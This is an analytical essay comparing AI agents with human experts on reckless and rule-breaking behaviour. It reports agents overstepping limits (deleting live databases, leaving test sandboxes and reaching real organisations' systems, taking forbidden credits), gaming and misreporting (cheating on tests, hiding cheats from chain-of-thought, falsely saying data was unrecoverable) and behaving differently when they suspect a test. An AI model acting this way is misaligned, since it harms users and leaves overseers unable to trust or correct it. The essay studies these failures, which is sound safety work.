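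Vaid's agents also responded to dissent. When a team's record contained an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. This resembles Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. A single ally who answered correctly cut people's wrong answers to about a quarter. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of Vaid's agents cheated despite a warning. A note that an honest agent left in the record, rather than in the chat, had almost no effect.

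Cheating also spread when nothing labelled it as accepted. Vaid connected 256 agents in a network, planted one that always cheated, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Across 12 networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they posted none.

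### Nobody's job

Agents can also be less careful in a team even when no one sets a bad example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

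Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 for two less capable models. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a team will behave on a task is therefore hard to predict from how its model behaves alone or how the team did on another task.

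Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The average gap on the sepsis task was 24 points. It shrank to 17 after they accounted for testing and noticing, and to 4 after they also accounted for attempts to fix the program. Teams thus seem to have failed more by not acting on problems than by missing them. This explanation rests on statistical adjustment because the researchers did not vary the three behaviours experimentally, and it worked less well for the news task.

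In a classic 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One apparent participant, whose voice was a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. A 2011 analysis covering more than 7,700 people confirmed that bystanders help less when others are present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

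The causes probably differ. A bystander may fear looking foolish or assume that someone else has already called for help. A coding agent is assigned part of the program and trained to stay within its instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often sensible, since an agent that changes things outside its task can do damage. In a team, however, a problem that spans several parts may not be assigned to any agent.

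Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help. Neither did having the agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were asked to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. It worked best when the project manager also wrote a safety document at the start. Across the models, that combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, to slightly above the single agent's share. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more conservative, because it had little effect on how often they tested the program or noticed harm.

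All five models were Anthropic's, and on these tasks more safety always meant less business success. A team that caught fewer cases saved more money, so the gap could partly reflect a different reading of the instructions. Still, naming one person with the authority to stop work is standard practice in many dangerous occupations, and here it helped agents that had no fear of blame.

### What punishment hides

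Blame can deter carelessness, but it can also stop people from admitting mistakes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes something similar in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. By the end, words associated with cheating were 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions were 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

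The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it doesn't mean the model disclosed 61% fewer cheats. If signs of cheating in the solutions track the number of cheats, the cheats the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it openly mentioned fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the change.

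Hospitals have a similar problem. In 1996 Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight nursing units at two US hospitals. She had expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more on record. Recorded error rates differed about tenfold between units. She argued that nurses in the well-led units felt safe reporting mistakes, while those who feared punishment kept quiet. Eight units are too few to confirm this, but the study shows why a low count of reported errors can be a bad sign.

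A nurse who hides an error knows about it and wants to avoid punishment, but a model can leave out a shortcut without any intent to hide it. If attempts that mention a shortcut score lower than attempts that take it silently, training makes silence more common. In both cases, the supervisor loses information and the undetected errors harm people.

Some hospitals encourage reporting by promising not to punish honest mistakes. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried a loosely similar approach with a language model. They first trained it to admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following misleading hints. It cheated undetected in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first step. The model still cheated, but a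 supervisor could see the cheating and change the reward.

### Many copies of one colleague

Colleagues in a profession share training and habits, but they still vary. In 1973 John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn found that surgeons removed tonsils at a rate of 13 per 10,000 people in one part of Vermont and 151 per 10,000 in another. Local custom can evidently make doctors within an area alike but very different from doctors in neighbouring areas, so a bad habit in one town may never spread to the next.

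Copies of one AI model start with the same tendencies everywhere, but they don't always act alike, because software usually picks each word partly at random and their instructions and records differ. About 44% of Luna's copies cheated after reading the sentence about acceptance. But a small change in the situation moved nearly all of them in the same direction, and no copy of Opus 5.5 cheated when faced with the same temptation.

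Even a weak similarity between decisions can matter a great deal. Suppose n agents each have a chance p of making a mistake, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they always coincide. Then:

variance of the number of mistakes = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The square root of the variance shows how far the number of mistakes typically is from its average. If 1,000 agents each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, the average is 100 mistakes. The number typically differs from this by about 9 if the mistakes are independent, but by about 95 if ρ is only 0.1. Mistakes within a profession are somewhat correlated too, but the evidence here suggests that the correlation is higher among copies in the same situation. No one seems to have measured ρ for both groups on the same task.

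Uniformity also makes correction easier. A developer can retrain a model and replace every copy within days, whereas a profession may take years to drop a bad practice. But the update can also introduce a new fault into every copy just as quickly.

Agents can also lose a bad habit more easily than people, because most of them start each job without any memory of the last. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved two problems in a single conversation, the second with an empty record. Of those that could see an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty throughout. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated. People in a profession remember past work, which is one way repeated success can turn rule-breaking into routine. Agents could acquire a similar memory if they save accepted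 work where later copies can read it, or if developers train new models on that work. Vaid considers it an open problem whether this would make the cheating last.

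## What the record of deployed systems shows

Developers publish some figures on how often their agents act recklessly, and some accounts of what happened in the worst cases. This evidence is closer to an agent's real job than tests with lotteries and mazes, although most of it comes from the companies that sell the agents. There is also a record for driverless cars, with better counts and a direct comparison with humans.

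### Destructive actions, model by model

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a test that tempts a model to do damage. The model takes over a half-finished job that is hard to complete without side effects. It has little time and can't ask a person for advice. Another model simulates the computer system by making up the result of each command. The tested model fails if it takes a destructive or highly risky action, or if it gives up without looking properly for a safe way to finish.

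Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and gave up too soon in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, gives the combined failure rate as 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Because that rate includes giving up, some of the improvement may come from greater persistence rather than fewer destructive actions.

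The incidents behind the guide analogy came from real use of earlier versions, and they involved mistakes a hurried engineer could also have made. A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that no longer produced useful results. The model stopped every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted code-related material it was preparing for a colleague on a public web page, against the colleague's wishes.

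Later models did not improve steadily. In June, Anthropic compared models by restarting real coding sessions just before a destructive step, as in its steering tests. Mythos 5 was about as destructive as Mythos Preview, and both were more destructive than Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The damage from Mythos 5 also tended to be larger, such as changes to a shared database instead of local code. Anthropic called this an apparent regression, though it flagged only 1–2% of sessions as destructive.

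By September the figures looked better. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, in each case to finish the user's task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) covers one kind of recklessness, trying to leave the sandbox (the closed-off computer environment in which an agent works). Opus 5.5 tried this in 1.5% of scenarios designed to tempt it. Anthropic rated all the attempts as low severity because the model only read what it reached, stopped when it met a stronger barrier and reported what it had done.

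A model that takes fewer reckless actions is not necessarily more cautious in other ways. In Anthropic's agent tests, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

OpenAI has measured something similar. In its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, OpenAI reports that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when a user had edited files during the session. It therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The new model scored 0.75 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. These scores are not comparable with Anthropic's percentages because the tasks and graders differ. Some test descriptions also lack detail. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that OpenAI does not describe exactly what its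 test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions measures. Google's figures on unmentioned cheating, which came from a small training run, measure something else.

### The choice of denominator

The most serious known events happened in tests of hacking skill that turned out to have access to the real internet. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, reported cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

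The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the results of the company's own searches.

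| Record | Incidents | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tests of Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately on | 9 | 43 runs | about 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of hacking tests that might have had internet access | 3 | about 141,000 transcripts | about 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's widest search | 4 | about 481 million transcripts | about 1 in 120 million |

The rows do not count exactly the same thing, but most of the gap exists because the model had both a reason to break into something and a connection to a real target in few of the 481 million transcripts. It had both in every UK run, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. A forecast of what an agent will do at a company therefore depends on how often its work will resemble the UK test. The one-in-120-million figure is reassuring only for a similar mix of work.

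### Fewer failures, larger failures

Anthropic saw more incidents with Mythos Preview than with its predecessor, even though the newer model was less reckless in tests. The company attributes this mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to worse behaviour in the early versions. The guide analogy accounts for the effect of more and harder jobs, but the worst event can also become larger when the number of jobs stays the same.

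Suppose an older agent fails in 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, and one person loses an hour of work each time. A newer agent fails in 100, but one of those failures wipes a database that 5,000 people use, and each of them loses an hour. The failure rate has fallen by 90%, but the total time lost has risen from 1,000 hours to more than 5,000. The evaluation that the researcher wanted to stop is a small real example. The same mistaken command would have harmed nobody else if it had been run on a private machine.

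Developers' corrections may also reduce the rate of small failures before the rate of large ones. A common failure appears many times in training and testing, so engineers notice it and can check whether a change has worked. A failure that happens once in a million sessions may not appear in testing at all. If 1,000 test runs produce no severe failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 3,000 severe failures.

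### When the model suspects a test

Models can often distinguish a test from real work. The UK institute showed Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview pairs of real and imitation sessions and asked which was which. Mythos 5 answered correctly 84% of the time and Mythos Preview 72%, while guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Yet in the institute's tests of whether it would sabotage safety research, Mythos 5 almost never mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test 29% of the time during Anthropic's testing.

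A model may behave better when its situation looks like a test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic quoted by Mowshowitz, compares such a model to a brilliant candidate in an imperial Chinese examination, who would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics whatever he believed. On this view, a rising score partly measures how well the model predicts what the examiner wants.

But suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in a simulated vending business, saw something similar in Claude Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5. The model reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", though it still refused to commit insurance fraud. The F-16 instructor in the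 simulated dogfights, by contrast, kept his cautious habits even though a collision could not hurt him. Since suspicion can make a model behave better or worse, nobody can simply adjust the published rates upwards to allow for it.

Self-measurement adds other problems. Anthropic designs most of these tests and often has one Claude model grade another. It also changes the tests from card to card, which improves them but means that results from different cards can't be compared directly. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it first used Mythos Preview widely inside the company, but later concluded that the review had not tested long sessions hard enough, because the worst behaviours are rare and only a small group had access. To its credit, Anthropic published that conclusion and the incidents, even though doing so would make it look less safe than a developer that published neither.

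### Ten models in the same seven tasks

An independent test that gives every model the same tasks avoids some of these problems. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks. In one, the agent had to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. It could scale the service back and apply for an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers made eight versions of each task and ran each version three times per model, for 1,680 samples.

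Agents took the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1%. The table divides these by version, using counts worked out from the published rates.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 samples |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, proper route open | 4 |
| Same, but the agent is watched | 6 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical and failure threatens survival | 3 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
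| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, proper route blocked | 37 |

Raising the stakes did not change the rate of shortcuts, but blocking the proper route raised it about ninefold. An agent at a permission check also faces a blocked route. In most of the cases, the agents had tried the proper route before taking the shortcut. When the route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The 5.1% figure slightly overstates misbehaviour because it includes 18 shortcuts in versions that allowed them.

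Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%). They took the shortcut at rates of 17.3% and 16.7%, respectively, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Capability doesn't explain this pattern well, because the larger Gemini model took the shortcut about as often as the smaller one, and the two models that never took it are also capable.

I think it is roughly right that the developer's training matters more than capability, but this study alone cannot establish it. It included only two models from each of the three largest developers. The eight other models averaged 2.2%, and given the small number of tasks and models, the gap between them and the Gemini models could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 28 percentage points. A model that never took the shortcut in 168 samples could still have a true rate of about 2%. Developers also differ in more than how they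 train for caution, including in their data and in how well their models suit the test software.

Anthropic's models also show no consistent relationship between capability and behavior. Mythos 5 was more destructive than the less capable Opus 4.8, but the still more capable Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Changes to the training of one model or a close successor provide better evidence. Mythos Preview's severe incidents stopped after Anthropic adjusted its training, and after OpenAI introduced a simulated user, the score it was meant to raise went up.

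The agent's situation also affects whether it takes a shortcut. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked versions of the three worst tasks with the Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples. Without any retraining, a reminder of the policy cut this to 4, and so did an approved way to report that the task was blocked.

### Deleted databases

Some of the best-documented failures in ordinary use are deletions by coding agents. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began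 to separate its customers' test databases from their live ones.

The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", but that doesn't establish whether a pattern like "desperation" was active when it ran the command. The ban on changes is much clearer evidence. The agent crossed an explicit limit, which makes this recklessness in Anthropic's sense.

Another deletion that month was closer to an honest mistake. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it tried to move overwrote the one before. A more careful agent would have checked that the folder existed, but this one broke no stated rule.

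Human experts delete databases too. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab, working late at night on a fault, deleted a directory from the wrong server. The engineer noticed within seconds, but by then only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained. Several backup methods turned out not to work, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of data. Fatigue is a plausible cause here but can't be one in the other two cases. All three cases show how much the damage depends on safeguards, since the same error does little harm when there is a separate test database or a working backup.

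Nobody knows how many deletions agents or engineers cause per thousand hours of work, so these cases cannot show which group is more careful.

### Driverless cars

Researchers can measure road crashes per mile driven, but they lack a comparable denominator for coding. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study comparing the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in four American urban areas with human crash rates in the same areas.

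| Kind of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% fewer |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% fewer |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% fewer |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% fewer |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% fewer |

The estimate for serious injuries is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. Deaths are even rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would average fewer than one fatal crash over that distance. Waymo's employees did the analysis, but outsiders can check much of the data because US regulators require the company to report its crashes.

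A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers of the latest models. Comparing against the latest models helps address the possible objection that Waymo's cars are newer than average.

Waymo's software does not drink, tire or look at a phone. This must account for part of its advantage over human drivers, since about 30% of US road deaths involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, examined more than 5,000 crashes. It attributed about a third to incapacity, such as drunkenness or falling asleep, or to failure to notice a hazard, including through distraction. Most of the rest involved other errors, such as driving too fast or misjudging what someone else would do. Removing fatigue, drink and distraction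 would still leave about two thirds of crashes, and Waymo has far fewer than that.

Another Waymo study suggests a larger role for attention. John Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 real fatal crashes, putting the simulated driver in the position of the one who had to respond to someone else's error. A model of an unimpaired human who always watched the hazard avoided 10 of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 12. The two studies are compatible, since one looked at what caused crashes and the other at who could have avoided them. Constant attention seems to explain much of Waymo's advantage in reacting to others. Its advantage in not causing crashes probably also comes from its driving style, including keeping to speed limits.

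Waymo's cars also fail in ways that would be odd in a competent human driver. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas counted at least 19 times that the cars illegally passed a school bus that had stopped for children. Five of these came after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. Nobody was hurt, and human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses millions of times a year. But those drivers are usually impatient or inattentive, whereas Waymo's software presumably misinterpreted the situation. Because the cars share software, a flaw in it can cause the same error in every city at once.

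Later that month a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark, and some of the cars stopped and blocked traffic. Stopping was the cautious action, but so many cars did it at once that it became a hazard.

### Collision costs and office work

Driving systems show that an agent with nothing at stake can be safer than a person who could die, but their designers have an easier problem than the designers of a general agent. The worst harm in driving is a collision, and a designer can build a penalty for it into the training or the planning software. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), researchers at Waymo and Google trained a driving program on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. Adding simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road cut failures in the hardest situations by over 38% compared with imitation alone. This was a research program, and Waymo does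 not publish the full design of the software it uses on public roads.

In the shortcut rule, the penalty C is large and the grader almost never misses a crash. Simulation also gives the software practice with rare collisions. An office agent can do harm in many more ways, few of them visible at the time.

The school buses may be an example of the same difficulty within driving. Passing a stopped bus almost never causes a collision, so a penalty for collisions would do little to discourage it. The law forbids it because there is occasionally a child the driver cannot see. A designer has to add a separate rule, and the software has to recognise when it applies. Much of what an office agent should avoid also needs separate rules, and nobody can write them all in advance.

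### Long sessions

A language model's work often gets worse as a session goes on, which is the nearest thing it has to fatigue. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks with the instructions either all at once or spread over several messages. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions were spread out. The models' best results fell by only about 16%, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details early and then stick to their guesses. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

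Agents seem to become less reliable during long jobs partly because more steps give them more chances to make an error. An agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each step will probably make at least one error in 1,000 steps, even if it is as reliable at the end as at the beginning. Showing a real decline requires measuring whether the error rate per step rises as the job goes on.

In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, so that the only difficulty was carrying out a long series of simple steps. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on. When the researchers filled the record of earlier steps with wrong answers, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes at the next step. Models that reasoned before each answer mostly did not show this effect.

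The cause is quite different from human fatigue. Sleep loss changes the brain, but a model's weights stay the same throughout a task while the text it works from grows longer and fills with its own guesses and errors. Because the model learned by predicting the next words, it may continue a record full of mistakes by making more.

Misconduct early in a session may also make further misconduct more likely. The UK institute gave models sessions in which an AI research assistant had already begun to sabotage a safety project. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. None of the models started such sabotage on its own in the institute's tests, and such a session may never occur in real use.

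There is less evidence on whether long sessions alone make agents less cautious. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). But all the agents drifted to some extent, and the drift was associated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the session.

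An operator can undo this kind of decline in seconds by starting a new session with a short summary of the old one, whereas a tired guide needs a night's sleep. But the new session contains only what is in the summary, so if the summary omits an instruction like Lemkin's to change nothing without permission, the agent may make changes without asking.

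## Which findings about human experts apply to AI agents

An agent can get worse over a long session, as a tired guide does, but for a different reason. A forecaster who wants to use research on guides, pilots and surgeons to predict how agents will behave needs a way to tell in advance which findings will transfer. Toxicologists face the same problem when they test a chemical on rats to learn what it does to people, and philosophers of science have studied how they solve it.

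### A test for transfer

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because a shared feature weakens the comparison if it works against the predicted result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars too. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, while Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. Yet the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, even though it was less like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder.

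In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter rules. She accepted an analogy only if the two things shared observable features, those features were causally linked to the predicted one, and the two things had no known essential difference. These rules exclude some good predictions, such as one Benjamin Franklin made in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between that property and the other twelve.

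Which differences between human experts and AI agents are essential depends on what we want to predict. An agent's inability to die matters a great deal for a finding about fear of falling, but hardly at all for a finding about who gets the hardest climbs. Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy allows for this. He requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the predicted one, and no critical difference that would break this connection in the new case.

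The philosopher Daniel Steel's method of comparative process tracing includes guidance on where to look for such a difference. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, illustrates it with aflatoxins, poisons made by mould. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but tests on mice found no such effect, so researchers needed to know which animal people resemble. The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in all three species, but in the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively while rats and people do not, so the rat is the better guide. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the general rule, which is to compare the stages closest to the outcome, through which any effect has to pass.

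One objection is that anyone who knew enough about people to make this comparison would no longer need to study the rat. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle and answers that comparing a few well-chosen stages can be enough. Khosrowi doubts that this helps much when the effect lies in the future, as it does in forecasts about the next generation of agents, because the late stages haven't happened yet. Toxicologists may not feed people aflatoxin, but AI researchers can put an existing agent through a thousand simulated accidents. This advantage doesn't extend to models that haven't been built.

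Khosrowi also separates differences in amount, strength and basic structure. For a finding about how accidents teach caution, agents and people may differ in how many accidents they have seen, how much one accident changes their behaviour, and whether past accidents affect them at all. A forecaster can correct for the number of accidents only if the two groups are alike in the other two respects.

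According to *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022), Steel's method and the older work on analogy are similar in spirit, so a forecaster can combine them. The forecaster would identify the mechanism behind the human finding, check that the agent shares it (above all in the last steps before the behaviour), and look for a difference that would cancel or reverse the result.

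### Rare events, step by step

People choose differently when they learn about a risk from experience than when they read the odds. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by drawing sample outcomes. The students who gambled after sampling behaved as if the large loss were less likely than it was.

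The effect probably has two causes. The students typically drew about 15 samples, or seven or eight from each option, and there is a 48% chance that seven draws from the gamble include no loss. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explains the effect. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen.

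An experiment by Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, supports Barron and Ursino and also tests whether language models share the mechanism. People and two small models chose between a sure zero and a bet 100 times in a row. They saw the results of both options after every choice, so each player saw the rare outcome about ten times.

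| | Bet that usually wins 1 but loses 10 a tenth of the time | Bet that usually loses 1 but wins 10 a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the bet | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| People who took it | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82–90% | 33–49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74–85% | 14–16% |

The ranges cover two ways of showing the models their past results. People and models both tended to take the bad bet and refuse the good one, so judging by these totals, the human finding seems to apply to the models.

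The models' round-by-round choices look quite different from people's. After a 10-point loss, the models mostly avoided the bet in the next round, then returned to it almost at once. People switched away 33% of the time after the same loss and 22% of the time after a win. People's sensitivity to the loss was lowest three rounds later, then grew again for about ten rounds. Across four tasks, a rule of picking whichever option had the best result last time matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's.

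These models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh the evidence better. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested still chose mostly by average payoff when they saw past results instead of stated odds, so they may be working out frequencies from the record. The people in that study came closer to choosing the best average payoff when they saw past results than when they saw stated odds. A current reasoning agent may therefore give proper weight to rare accidents in its log. It can't do this for accidents missing from the log, and the same limit applies in training.

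A developer can pool the logs of millions of sessions and tell every agent how often an action goes wrong. This difference from human experts is the most likely to reverse the result, because the agent then has a description of the risk, and people who choose from descriptions tend to give rare events too much weight. Avalanche bulletins give mountain guides similar information. Both sources are incomplete, since bulletins don't cover every slope and a developer's logs only include harm that somebody noticed.

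A forecaster can expect agents to be too willing to risk rare harms they have not experienced. But how quickly people become less cautious after an accident is a poor guide to how quickly an agent will.

### Eight findings under the same test

| Finding about people | Likely mechanism | Do agents share it? | What could cancel or reverse it | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition is reliable only where feedback is regular | Learning from valid cues and prompt correction | Yes, in training | Graders can supply feedback that the real world delays | Yes |
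| Experience makes people underrate rare events | Small samples, and too little weight on rare events | Small samples, yes; weighting, in some models | Pooled records and stated odds | Partly |
| Success without accident loosens standards | Survival looks like proof of safety | In training and within a session | Most agents forget earlier jobs | Partly |
| Skilled people get harder tasks | Employers and clients match the job to the record | They don't need to | Limits on tools and permissions | Yes |
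| People spend safety gains on more risk | A safer tool makes bolder use attractive | Unknown, but their users do | Fixed rules, or users who don't notice the gain | Probably, through users |
| Thrill-seekers choose dangerous fields | Personal taste | No | Nothing to reverse | No |
| Accidents peak at middling experience | Confidence grows faster than skill | Not without lasting experience | Memory between jobs | No |
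| Injury rates fall with time in a job | People learn local hazards, and injured people leave | Not without memory | Good notes or retraining | No, but new starters are a useful comparison |

### Learning and feedback

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree that experts develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings contain valid cues and they get enough practice with rapid, clear feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Klein admired the snap judgements of fire commanders and Kahneman had spent his career documenting bad ones. Experienced nurses can recognise a dangerous infection in a newborn before blood tests detect it, but nobody develops a comparable ability to predict the price of a single stock, because no usable cues exist.

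Reinforcement learning also depends on feedback, so this finding should transfer well. A coding agent learns within seconds whether its program passes the tests, but it may never get feedback during training about delayed harm. Its judgement about passing tests should therefore be much better than its judgement about harm. Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had strong hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his hunches look correct. An agent gets similar false confirmation when it earns a high score for a shortcut the grader missed.

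A machine may learn in some settings where people can't. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judges with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from applying weak cues consistently. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so it would not automatically have that advantage.

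Kahneman and Klein also suggest that the experts Klein studied were less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because overconfidence put them in direct personal danger. This gives some support to the view that a personal stake makes people careful. But these experts' professions also have standard methods and clear feedback, so the effect of danger alone is hard to isolate.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of how success loosens standards. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights before the 1986 disaster. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. An agent's standards can loosen in the same way if shortcuts go unpunished in training or if a shared record contains cheats that were accepted. An agent that forgets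 each job won't grow complacent between jobs, but the people who supervise it may well stop checking after a hundred clean results.

### Who gets the dangerous work

New York State has published death rates for individual heart surgeons since the early 1990s. It adjusts the figures for how ill each surgeon's patients were, because a surgeon who took the hardest cases could otherwise look worse than a mediocre one. Skilled people get harder tasks more because of how employers and clients assign work than because of how experts think. The same pattern should therefore hold for AI agents, even if they are nothing like surgeons, as long as people keep giving the hardest work to whoever has the best record. The guide analogy depends on the same assumption.

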